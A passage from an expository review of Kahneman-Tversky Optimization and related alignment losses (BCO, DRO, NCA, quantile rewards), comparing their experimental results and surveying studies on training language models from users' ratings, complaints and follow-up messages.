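The simplified PPO gave every preferred reply a reward of +1 and every rejected reply −1, without using a reward model. It learned from a fixed set of replies instead of generating new ones, but still did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. This suggested that a binary label might be enough, although the method was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

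The human-aware methods did at least as well as the others at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. This is weak evidence for the idea, because the four methods also differ in other ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that nobody can call human-aware losses categorically better. DPO's loss is also human-aware, so that property can't explain why KTO would do better than DPO.

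### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues then trained the same seven models with KTO. They split each preference pair into two examples, labelling the preferred reply desirable and the other undesirable.

KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without that first step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters after a correction for multiple comparisons. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. KTO did better partly because DPO needs the fine-tuning. Models trained with DPO alone gave much longer replies and tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation. KTO kept replies at about their original length, and the two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with fine-tuning followed by KTO.

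All methods in this test used the usual learning rate for DPO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found too low for KTO, so the comparison may understate KTO's performance.

KTO's largest lead came from Zephyr-β-SFT, a model based on Mistral 7B. The researchers trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback, another preference dataset.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one reply per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
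| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

On GSM8K, KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points. The GSM8K scores for this model are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. With a test that size, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real but could easily be several points smaller or larger. On TydiQA, however, KTO lost 5 points.

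The last column shows KTO trained on only one of the two replies to each prompt. Even with half the data, it beat DPO on most of the benchmarks. In a similar test, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, where using one reply per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO. These differences are small relative to the margin of error, which is more than 3.5 points either way for each figure.

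Human judges saw a clearer difference on the same task. Workers at an annotation service compared the models' replies with the dataset's replies on 214 prompts. KTO won 72.9% of the time and DPO 62.1%, a significant gap. The researchers left out questions that needed special knowledge, such as programming.

In another test, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable replies when training Llama 7B and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. This is encouraging for products whose users mostly complain, but DPO was easy to beat here, because in the earlier experiment preference training had added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

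KTO gains much less from desirable replies alone. A model trained with KTO on only these replies averaged 31.1 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies. Hugging Face notes that some developers have successfully trained on only desirable or only undesirable replies, and advises a conservative learning rate when all the replies are undesirable.

### Changing parts of the formula

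To find out which parts of KTO matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the Zephyr experiment with altered versions.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Steep for losses, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Desirable replies count half | 47.0 | 30.5 |
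| Desirable replies count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The shape of the value function mattered most. In the fourth row, the function no longer flattens for losses, so desirable replies that are very unlikely under the policy keep their full influence. Both scores fell by about 10 points. In the fifth row, the function doesn't flatten at all, so the model can keep lowering its training loss by making undesirable replies less and less likely. Its BBH score collapsed.

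The reference point seems to matter less. Holding it at zero lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points, which is less than one standard error if the test had 200 questions. The BBH score fell by a similar amount, which is some reason to think the effect is real.

Removing the reference model saves memory. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on some tasks and worse on others, and was more sensitive to the weights. The version in the table used a $\lambda_D$ of 1.75, and changing that to 1.5 or 2 lowered both scores by several points.

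### Why might KTO do better than DPO?

Splitting a pair gives KTO two examples where DPO has one. This can't fully explain why KTO does well, because it also did well with one reply per prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems as further explanations, in addition to the noise filter.

One theorem shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt, which comparisons cannot detect, changes how much people value those replies under prospect theory if the reference point stays fixed. A perfect fit to people's preferences therefore doesn't determine how much they value the replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

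The proof is correct, but the explanation is speculative. If the reference point were the average reward of replies to that prompt, it would rise by the same amount as the rewards, and the values wouldn't change. Because the shift leaves the best policy unchanged, the theorem also gives no reason to expect KTO to find a better policy.

The other theorem is about people who disagree. Suppose that a prompt has two replies, $y_a$ and $y_b$, and that a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefer $y_a$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss then satisfies

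$$\frac{\pi^*(y_a \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}$$

DPO multiplies the odds of the majority's reply by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, which may not be enough to make that reply the more likely one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.5 for a majority of 51%, about 58 for 60%, and 59,049 for 75%. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write the minority's reply, $y_b$, then a model trained with a 60% majority will still write $y_b$ more often. Even large multipliers may be too small for long replies, whose probabilities often differ by much more.

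A KTO update, by contrast, always makes the majority's reply more likely relative to the other. The theorem requires the two weights to be equal, and its proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed during the update and that there are no other replies.

The two methods differ less than it sounds, because DPO also moves the model towards the majority's reply. Its multiplier is always above 1, and it stops at a compromise between the votes and the reference model. The theorem compares the point where DPO stops with the direction of a single KTO step, so it doesn't show how far KTO moves the model in practice. KTO's steps become very small when replies are far from the reference point.

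It also isn't obvious that a model should follow a 51% majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They add that the models people use affect their preferences, so widely used KTO-trained models might make those preferences more alike.

### How much work does prospect theory do?

KTO's default settings contain no loss aversion. Desirable and undesirable replies both have a weight of 1, so at the same distance from the reference point, a thumbs-down changes the model as strongly as a thumbs-up. The recommended range instead favours desirable replies, giving them up to one and a half times the total weight of undesirable ones.

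Explanations of KTO often miss this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it lists a default of 1 for both weights. Hugging Face describes the weighting as a reflection of human loss aversion, but its defaults are also 1, and it recommends changing them only to correct for unequal numbers of labels.

Adding loss aversion made the results worse. In the Zephyr experiment, giving undesirable replies twice the weight of desirable ones, the setting closest to the human median of 2.25, lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that on most benchmarks, producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. They think a developer trying to prevent toxic replies might need to give undesirable replies more weight. This is reasonable, since a harmless mistake and an insult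 both score zero on a mathematics test.

Loss aversion would also undermine the theorem about disagreement. If undesirable replies had 2.25 times the weight of desirable ones, a 60–40 split would push both replies down overall, because the 40% who dislike the majority's reply would count for more than the 60% who like it.

KTO keeps diminishing sensitivity but makes it much more extreme. In Tversky and Kahneman's function, the slope 60 units from the reference point is still 61% of the slope at 1 unit, while in KTO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, it is about 1%. This flattening lets KTO ignore unusual replies, and the experiments support it better than any other part of the formula. The same curve could be justified without research on gambling, as a way to limit the effect of mislabelled data.

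KTO leaves out the weighting function on the grounds that people never see the full range of replies a model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, later added a version of it. They started from the finding that language models usually improve more when they train on fresh replies from the current policy than on a fixed dataset. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, fresh replies raised win rates on instruction-following by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 for KTO, DPO and a third method. They argue that a person's impression of what a model can write is closer to its current output than to an old dataset, and that this impression gives too much weight to extreme outcomes.

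Their version regularly updates the reference model and limits how much some tokens can influence training. With these changes, a fixed dataset worked as well as fresh replies, as long as the initial reference model gave the dataset's text a high enough probability. This result doesn't test the psychology, because Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of winning money, without measuring whether they do.

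Prospect theory therefore helped KTO's inventors find a good formula, but it explains little of why the formula works. Tversky and Kahneman studied how people react to sums of money, whereas KTO applies their idea to changes in a reply's log-probability, which users never see.

### Labels made from comparisons

KTO could let companies train models on feedback they already have. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh gives the example of customer conversations, which a company could label desirable if they led to a sale and undesirable if they didn't. A sale is an even less direct measure of a reply's quality than eBay's stars were of a translation's, since a customer may leave because of the price.

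The experiments used only labels made by splitting preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this way of labelling a naive assumption that they made for simplicity.

A label made by splitting a pair is still comparative feedback. In the earlier example, with replies worth 2 and 1 to one prompt and 9 and 8 to another, splitting the pairs makes the reply worth 2 desirable and the reply worth 8 undesirable. A user who presses thumbs-up for anything above 5 would give both replies the opposite label. Labels from split pairs always favor the better reply to each prompt, so KTO avoids the mistake it can make with real ratings.

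Keeping one reply per prompt doesn't remove this advantage, because the person who made the judgment saw both replies and the label still depends on both. The same is true when the researchers discard 90% of the desirable replies. These tests show that KTO can learn without having both replies in its data, but they don't show whether it can learn from the judgments of people who saw only one.

Most developers who try KTO can repeat this shortcut, because Hugging Face's software accepts a preference dataset and splits the pairs automatically. For ratings on a scale, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling replies that score above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable, and giving more weight to scores far from the threshold. A single threshold doesn't account for some raters being harsher than others.

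The researchers point out that the three preference datasets in the main experiments also don't represent the wider population. They hope cheaper feedback will make it easier to hear from groups that such datasets neglect. Among other questions, they left open how KTO would work with fresh replies from the policy and with other kinds of model. *Humanline* has since tested KTO with fresh replies, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one word after another.

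Ethayarajh and colleagues also call for tests in which people use the trained models in real settings. In their own study, human judges working for an annotation service compared finished replies rather than asking the models their own questions.

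## 2024 to 2026: other methods, and tests on real users' feedback

KTO showed that single labelled replies can train a language model, at least when the labels come from comparisons. Other teams have since trained models on similar data with quite different loss functions, and their results help to show how much KTO's own loss matters. Researchers have also begun to examine whether models can learn anything useful from real users' reactions.

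Any method for unpaired data has to deal with the unknown $Z(x)$ in the formula for the best policy. Rearranged, that formula reads

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$$

The best policy makes a reply more likely if its reward is above $V(x)$ and less likely if it is below. $V(x)$ is therefore a baseline for each prompt, higher for prompts the reference model answers well. The baseline cancels in DPO, while KTO uses a single number for the whole batch.

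### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as classification. Their method, BCO, needs the same data as KTO and trains the policy so that the implied reward $r_\theta$, defined as in KTO, predicts the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta r_\theta(x,y) - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\big[w(x)\,\log \sigma(\delta - \beta r_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

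Without the shift $\delta$ and the weight $w(x)$, this is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. It is closely related to DPO. If $\beta r_\theta$ is $a$ for a liked reply and $b$ for a disliked reply to the same prompt, the two losses are

$$\text{DPO: } \log\big(1 + e^{b-a}\big) \qquad \text{classifier: } \log\big(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big)$$

The classifier's loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits how large the DPO loss can be. At the start of training, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so the classifier's loss is 1.39 and the DPO loss is 0.69.

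The extra terms, $e^{-a} + e^{b}$, can become large if training moves both replies in the same direction. With $a$ at 5 and $b$ at 3, they sum to 20.1. BCO therefore sets $\delta$ halfway between the average value of the liked replies and that of the disliked ones. Here $\delta$ would be 4, which reduces the sum to 0.7.

The weight $w(x)$ corrects for differences between the prompts behind liked and disliked replies. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so that most thumbs-up are for writing and most thumbs-down are for code. A small classifier estimates from the prompt how likely a thumbs-up is, and $w(x)$ is that probability divided by the probability of a thumbs-down. Suppose users rate 100 writing replies, liking 80, and 100 coding replies, liking 20. Each thumbs-down then has a weight of 4 for writing and 1/4 for code, so the weighted thumbs-down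 total 80 for writing and 20 for code, the same as the thumbs-up.

This only partly replaces $V(x)$. In the earlier example, the replies to prompt A were worth 2 and 1, and the replies to prompt B were worth 9 and 8. Nearly every reply to a prompt like A gets a thumbs-down, and BCO gives those labels little weight, so it hardly pushes the model from the reply worth 2 towards the one worth 1. But the thumbs-up on the reply worth 8 keeps its full weight and still moves the model away from the one worth 9.

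Jung and colleagues tested BCO on two small models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic's HH preferences, KTO improved the win rate about half as much as DPO. The classifier loss with $\delta$ did better than DPO for StableLM on HH and for Mistral on UltraFeedback.

They also simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by labelling UltraFeedback replies with a helpfulness score of 5 as liked and all others as disliked, with a separate dataset for each of three chatbots. BCO improved both models on all three datasets, but KTO did not improve StableLM on two of them. On the GPT-3.5 Turbo dataset, StableLM's win rate against that chatbot's replies was 12.2% with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with $\delta$ alone, 14.8% with $w(x)$ alone and 16.2% with both.

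In another test, most liked replies came from one task and most disliked replies from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a liked and a disliked reply, KTO made StableLM worse at the task with mostly disliked replies than it had been before training. BCO without $w(x)$ also made it worse, while full BCO improved it. A chatbot's users could easily produce such data, since they complain most about whatever the chatbot does badly.

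### Direct Reward Optimisation

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, estimate $V(x)$ with a second neural network. They expect comparisons to become less useful as models improve, because people will find it harder to choose between two strong replies. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), needs a prompt, one reply and a reward $r$, which can be 1 for thumbs-up and 0 for thumbs-down, or a score on a finer scale. It trains the policy and the network to make the two sides of the rearranged formula equal:

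$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose the reference model writes two replies equally often, users always like one and dislike the other, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $V(x) = \log\frac{e^1 + e^0}{2} \approx 0.62$. The liked reply's reward is 0.38 above this baseline and the disliked reply's is 0.62 below it, so the replies' probabilities change from 50% each to 73% and 27%. If users dislike both replies, $V(x)$ is 0, both rewards equal the baseline, and neither probability changes.

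DRO therefore avoids the mistake that KTO can make with accurate ratings. If every reply to prompt A gets a thumbs-down, the thumbs-down on the reply worth 2 has no effect. If raters gave scores instead of thumbs, DRO could also learn that the reply worth 2 is better than the reply worth 1. In COACH's terms, $r - V(x)$ works like an advantage, and the second network is the critic that COACH left out.

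Richemond and colleagues prove that only the best policy and the correct $V(x)$ minimize this loss, as long as the data covers every reply the reference model could write. They also show that the trained policy is close to the best one if the estimate of $V(x)$ is accurate. An accurate estimate is hard to get from real users' feedback, because users rarely send the same prompt twice. The network has to estimate this baseline from ratings of similar prompts, and if the estimate is too low, mediocre replies look good.

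DRO significantly outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. T5 is an older kind of language model, so the result is only modest evidence about current chatbots.

### Noise Contrastive Alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use scores for several replies to the same prompt. Their main dataset is again UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four replies each, all scored by GPT-4. Their method, NCA, first turns the scores $s_i$ of the $K$ replies into weights that add up to 1, and then uses these in the loss:

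$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i \log \sigma(\beta r_\theta(x,y_i)) + \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma(-\beta r_\theta(x,y_i))\right]$$

The $w_i$ term makes a reply more likely and the $1/K$ term makes it less likely. If four replies score 8, 6, 5 and 5 and $\alpha = 1$, their weights are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Only the first weight is above $1/K = 0.25$, so at the start of training the first reply becomes more likely and the other three less likely.

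Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 would give the same weights, because the baseline and a harsh rater's severity both cancel out. NCA takes absolute ratings as input but uses only the differences between replies to the same prompt. With a single reply, both terms have a weight of 1 and balance when the policy equals the reference model, so NCA can't learn from unpaired data.

Chen and colleagues also tested InfoNCA, a close relative of NCA that becomes identical to DPO when there are only two replies and one is simply labelled better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method:

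| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.2 |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9 |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 |

KTO scored lower than DPO on MT-bench and higher on AlpacaEval. NCA and InfoNCA beat DPO on MT-bench mostly because they used more replies per prompt. With only two, NCA scored 7.32 and InfoNCA 7.38, about the same as DPO.

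Training on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems worked much better with NCA than with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 on eight mathematics, programming and reasoning tests before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. A larger model averaged 56.3 before training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. DPO only requires the gap in likelihood between the two replies to grow, so it can make both less likely, including the correct solution. NCA and KTO adjust the probability of each reply separately, which may explain part of KTO's large lead over DPO on GSM8K.

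### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the reward so that the baseline is known in advance. It replaces a reply's score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's replies to the same prompt that score no higher. A reply that scores at least as high as 80% of them gets 0.8, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

Among the reference model's own replies, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, apart from ties. $Z(x)$ is then the same for all prompts and easy to calculate:

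$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

With $\beta$ at 1, the baseline $\beta \log Z$ is 0.54, so the best policy raises the probability of any reply that beats more than 54% of the reference model's replies. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the threshold rises to 77%. The method can then fit the policy by regression, as DRO does, but without a second network.

The disadvantage is that finding a quantile requires scores for several of the reference model's replies to each prompt. A reward model can easily provide these, but a user who presses thumbs-up once gives no information about the other replies.

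| Method | What it needs for each prompt | How it handles the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | One labelled reply | One number for the batch |
| BCO | One labelled reply | One number for all prompts, plus weights by kind of prompt |
| DRO | One rated reply | A network predicts it from the prompt |
| NCA | Two or more scored replies | It cancels between the replies |
| Quantile method | A scored reply and scores for several of the reference model's replies | It is a known constant |

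### Does KTO's loss matter?

The experiments suggest that KTO's exact formula isn't essential. BCO and DRO learn from single labels without prospect theory. BCO also kept up with DPO despite using the steep curve that lowered KTO's scores by about 10 points in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different models and benchmarks, so the steep curve may hurt performance only in some settings.

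KTO's reference point can also be replaced. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* uses the average implied reward of the correctly matched replies in each batch, an approach Ethayarajh and colleagues had deliberately avoided. In comparisons scored by an automatic judge, the trained model beat the original 65.9% of the time after training on one dataset and 62.3% after training on another. These results show that the simpler average works, but not that it is better than KTO's reference point.

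The evidence that KTO is worse than its rivals is less reliable. Each team was proposing a competing method and had more reason to tune its own than to tune KTO. Jung and colleagues also trained KTO, DPO and BCO at the same learning rate, 0.000001, a fifth of the rate KTO's inventors recommend. KTO's failure on mismatched prompts is more convincing than its other losses, because KTO uses a single reference point, which gives a clear reason to expect that failure.

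### Labels from answer checks and unit tests

Many developers now use KTO's loss with labels that don't come from people. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems. A program checked whether the final answer was right, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, labeled each reasoning step correct or incorrect. The training loss added a KTO term for the whole solution to another for the steps. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level problems, rose from 53.4% to 63.2%.

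Lin and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem and balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect ones for a fair comparison with methods that need pairs. They had solutions to pair, but chose KTO because it accepts a separate label for each step.

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) did something similar for programming. They split a correct program into functions and had a model write tests for each one. To label a new version of a function, they inserted it into the correct program and ran the tests. If a program fails because one of its four functions is wrong, ordinary KTO makes all four less likely. Their function-level term instead rewards the three correct functions and penalizes the faulty one.

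They report an 11.5% improvement over ordinary KTO on BigCodeBench Hard, a difficult programming benchmark, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The percentage appears to be relative. The model solved only 5.4% of the problems before training, so the gain over KTO is probably less than one percentage point.

The source of the labels also mattered. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model's judgments, the judge marked too many correct functions as failures, and training on its labels lowered performance. Lin and colleagues used a language model to judge the steps and still improved their models, but they had a reliable way to check the final answers.

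### What people write after a bad reply

The labels in all of these experiments came from existing preference datasets, model judges or automatic checks, not from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings by a chatbot's own users. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the conference version of BCO, comes closer. It includes a test on a dataset built from real users' queries, but the dataset's five-point ratings are annotations rather than feedback users gave by pressing a button. Meta has trained on its users' emoji reactions, while academic researchers studying real conversations have worked mainly with users' follow-up messages.

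A written reaction can contain more information than a rating. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one reply that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might get a score of 0.8, although they need different corrections.

People's reactions are messy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, responded to earlier claims that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful. They had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, try to improve flawed replies with and without seeing the feedback, but did not train either model on it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each rewrite had fixed the problem.

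They ran this test on simulated and real feedback. For the simulated feedback, a model took good replies to 500 difficult questions and made four flawed versions of each, each with a different kind of error, such as reversing cause and effect. It then wrote a complaint about each error, which produced 2,000 cases. The real feedback was 1,000 complaints that people typed in actual conversations.

| Feedback | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
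|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Simulated | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real, written | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real, written | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and it helped the smaller model more. The results for simulated feedback are fairly reliable because the researchers knew what the error was and human checks agreed well with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

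For the real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so the judge often disagreed with people about whether a rewrite had fixed the problem. The test also favors the rewrites made with feedback, because the judge assessed whether a rewrite addressed the user's complaint, and only one of the two versions came from a model given that complaint. A rewrite could also address a mistaken complaint and make the reply worse.

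Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out praise and complaints that reflected personal taste. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the recipe was bad for everyone else. If the same user had given a thumbs-down instead, it would have looked the same as a thumbs-down for a wrong answer. A model classified only 47.9% of the reactions it assessed as containing a lesson for all users.

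They then took the cases where only the rewrite made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked the judge which of the two rewrites was better overall. With real complaints, the judge chose the fixed version 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. With simulated complaints, where judgments of whether the problem was fixed were more reliable, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%, respectively. The judge seems to have missed many corrections or given more weight to style.

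This finding also affects how much to trust the method comparisons, because GPT-4 judged many of them. If user feedback mostly corrects mistakes that a model can't find by itself, a model judge may not detect the improvement.

### Training on follow-up messages

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on real users' follow-up messages to a model's replies. The messages came from 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The method doesn't use rating buttons or require anyone to label the messages as positive or negative.

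The method shows the model the user's next message $o$ and computes how that would have changed the probability of each token in the original reply:

$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the model's probability for the $i$-th token given the conversation up to that point, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability given the message $o$ as well. A token's value is positive if the message makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Training reinforces the tokens with positive values.

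In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains. If the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of continuing after it from 0.5 to 0.05, the values are 0.7 for "yes" and −2.3 for the continuation. Training then makes "yes" more likely and the continuation less likely, whereas KTO with a thumbs-down would make the whole reply less likely.

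The conversations provided about 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on them:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

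Most scores rose, usually by two points or less. The largest gain was 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval 2, but the same model got worse at Arena-Hard's mathematics and programming problems. The gains are encouraging because the replies came from other, older models, which makes the training signal less accurate.

These scores don't show how much the models learned from the content of the messages. A test with shuffled follow-up messages, like the eBay team's test with randomly reassigned stars, would make the result more convincing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person's preferences over time, but the users in that experiment were simulated.

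### When users thank a model for failing

If a deployed model keeps learning from its users for months, small mistakes in reading their reactions could accumulate. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated this kind of learning with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted in words. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The 127 trials lasted from two weeks to a year.

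When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp therefore built a separate reader that saw only the user's request and reaction. The simulated users provided all the reactions in the trials, but the reader was trained largely on real ones. Its first version used 39,775 written reactions from WildFB, a dataset drawn from WildChat that labels reactions with four levels of satisfaction, from rejection to thanks or praise. It gave a verdict on 66% of other WildFB reactions, and 94% of those verdicts matched the dataset's labels. However, it treated warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.

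The second version of the reader was trained on a larger model's labels for reactions in six public datasets and for some invented difficult cases. The larger model labeled about half of the real WildFB reactions as unclear. Even so, the new reader misclassified polite reactions as signs of success, and three of five trials collapsed after the first night of training.

If the model usually fails, many of the lessons can be bad even when the reader rarely mistakes a failure for a success. For example, if the model fails 80 of 100 tasks and the reader accepts 3% of the failures and 30% of the real successes as successes, it passes on an average of 2.4 failures and 6 successes. About 29% of the lessons then teach the model to repeat a failure. Across 97 of the two-week shopping trials, a higher share of failures among the lessons correlated with a worse final result (rank correlation −0.81).

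The third version first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five models close to one trained on the true outcomes. The models then slowly got worse, although their lessons were still mostly correct, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged themselves. Kongsilp attributes this to having too few lessons. The study used very small models and five trials per condition, so the exact timing may not carry over to larger systems.

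Reading users' reactions correctly didn't help when the users were misinformed. In a customer-service simulation, customers saw the conversation but not the database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. Chatbot users who ask about an unfamiliar subject are often in the same position, and a sincere thumbs-up from them would be just as misleading.

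## What the reward-button findings predict for chatbot ratings

Kongsilp's simulated customers sincerely thanked an agent that had failed them, and their thanks misled it. The reward-button experiments suggest other ways sincere ratings could mislead a chatbot's developer. They support six expectations about chatbot ratings, all of which a developer could test. These expectations are inferences, because none of the experiments involved a chatbot.

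### Trainers and chatbot users

Unlike the reward-button trainers, who set out to teach a behavior and could watch the agent change within minutes, chatbot users are trying to get something done and rarely see a rating have any effect. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that updating a deployed system directly from user feedback is risky because some users' feedback is malicious or unrepresentative. Developers therefore store the ratings and train on them later.

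Chatbots also have many users, who mostly don't rate responses. Sophie's teachers gave feedback almost constantly, but *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, rated only about 200 turns, or 0.6%. The average user produced 97 turns, so there was less than one rating per person. An algorithm can learn one trainer's habits from hundreds of ratings, but it can learn only the habits of large groups when each person gives so few.

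Several surveys connect the two lines of research, mainly by comparing methods. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) treats TAMER, COACH and learning from preferences as three foundational frameworks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) traces the field to earlier work on learning from preferences and covers uses well beyond language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* links the two directly, calling the method of Christiano and colleagues "TAMER-inspired". Lambert also cites TAMER and COACH alongside papers on language models.

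Product work is less closely connected to the reward-button studies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Meta chatbot on emoji reactions and cites none of them. It draws on recommendation systems, which learn from clicks and likes. That may be the closer comparison in one respect, because someone who reacts to a chatbot's message, like someone who clicks on a video, isn't trying to teach the system.

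### Silence is not neutral

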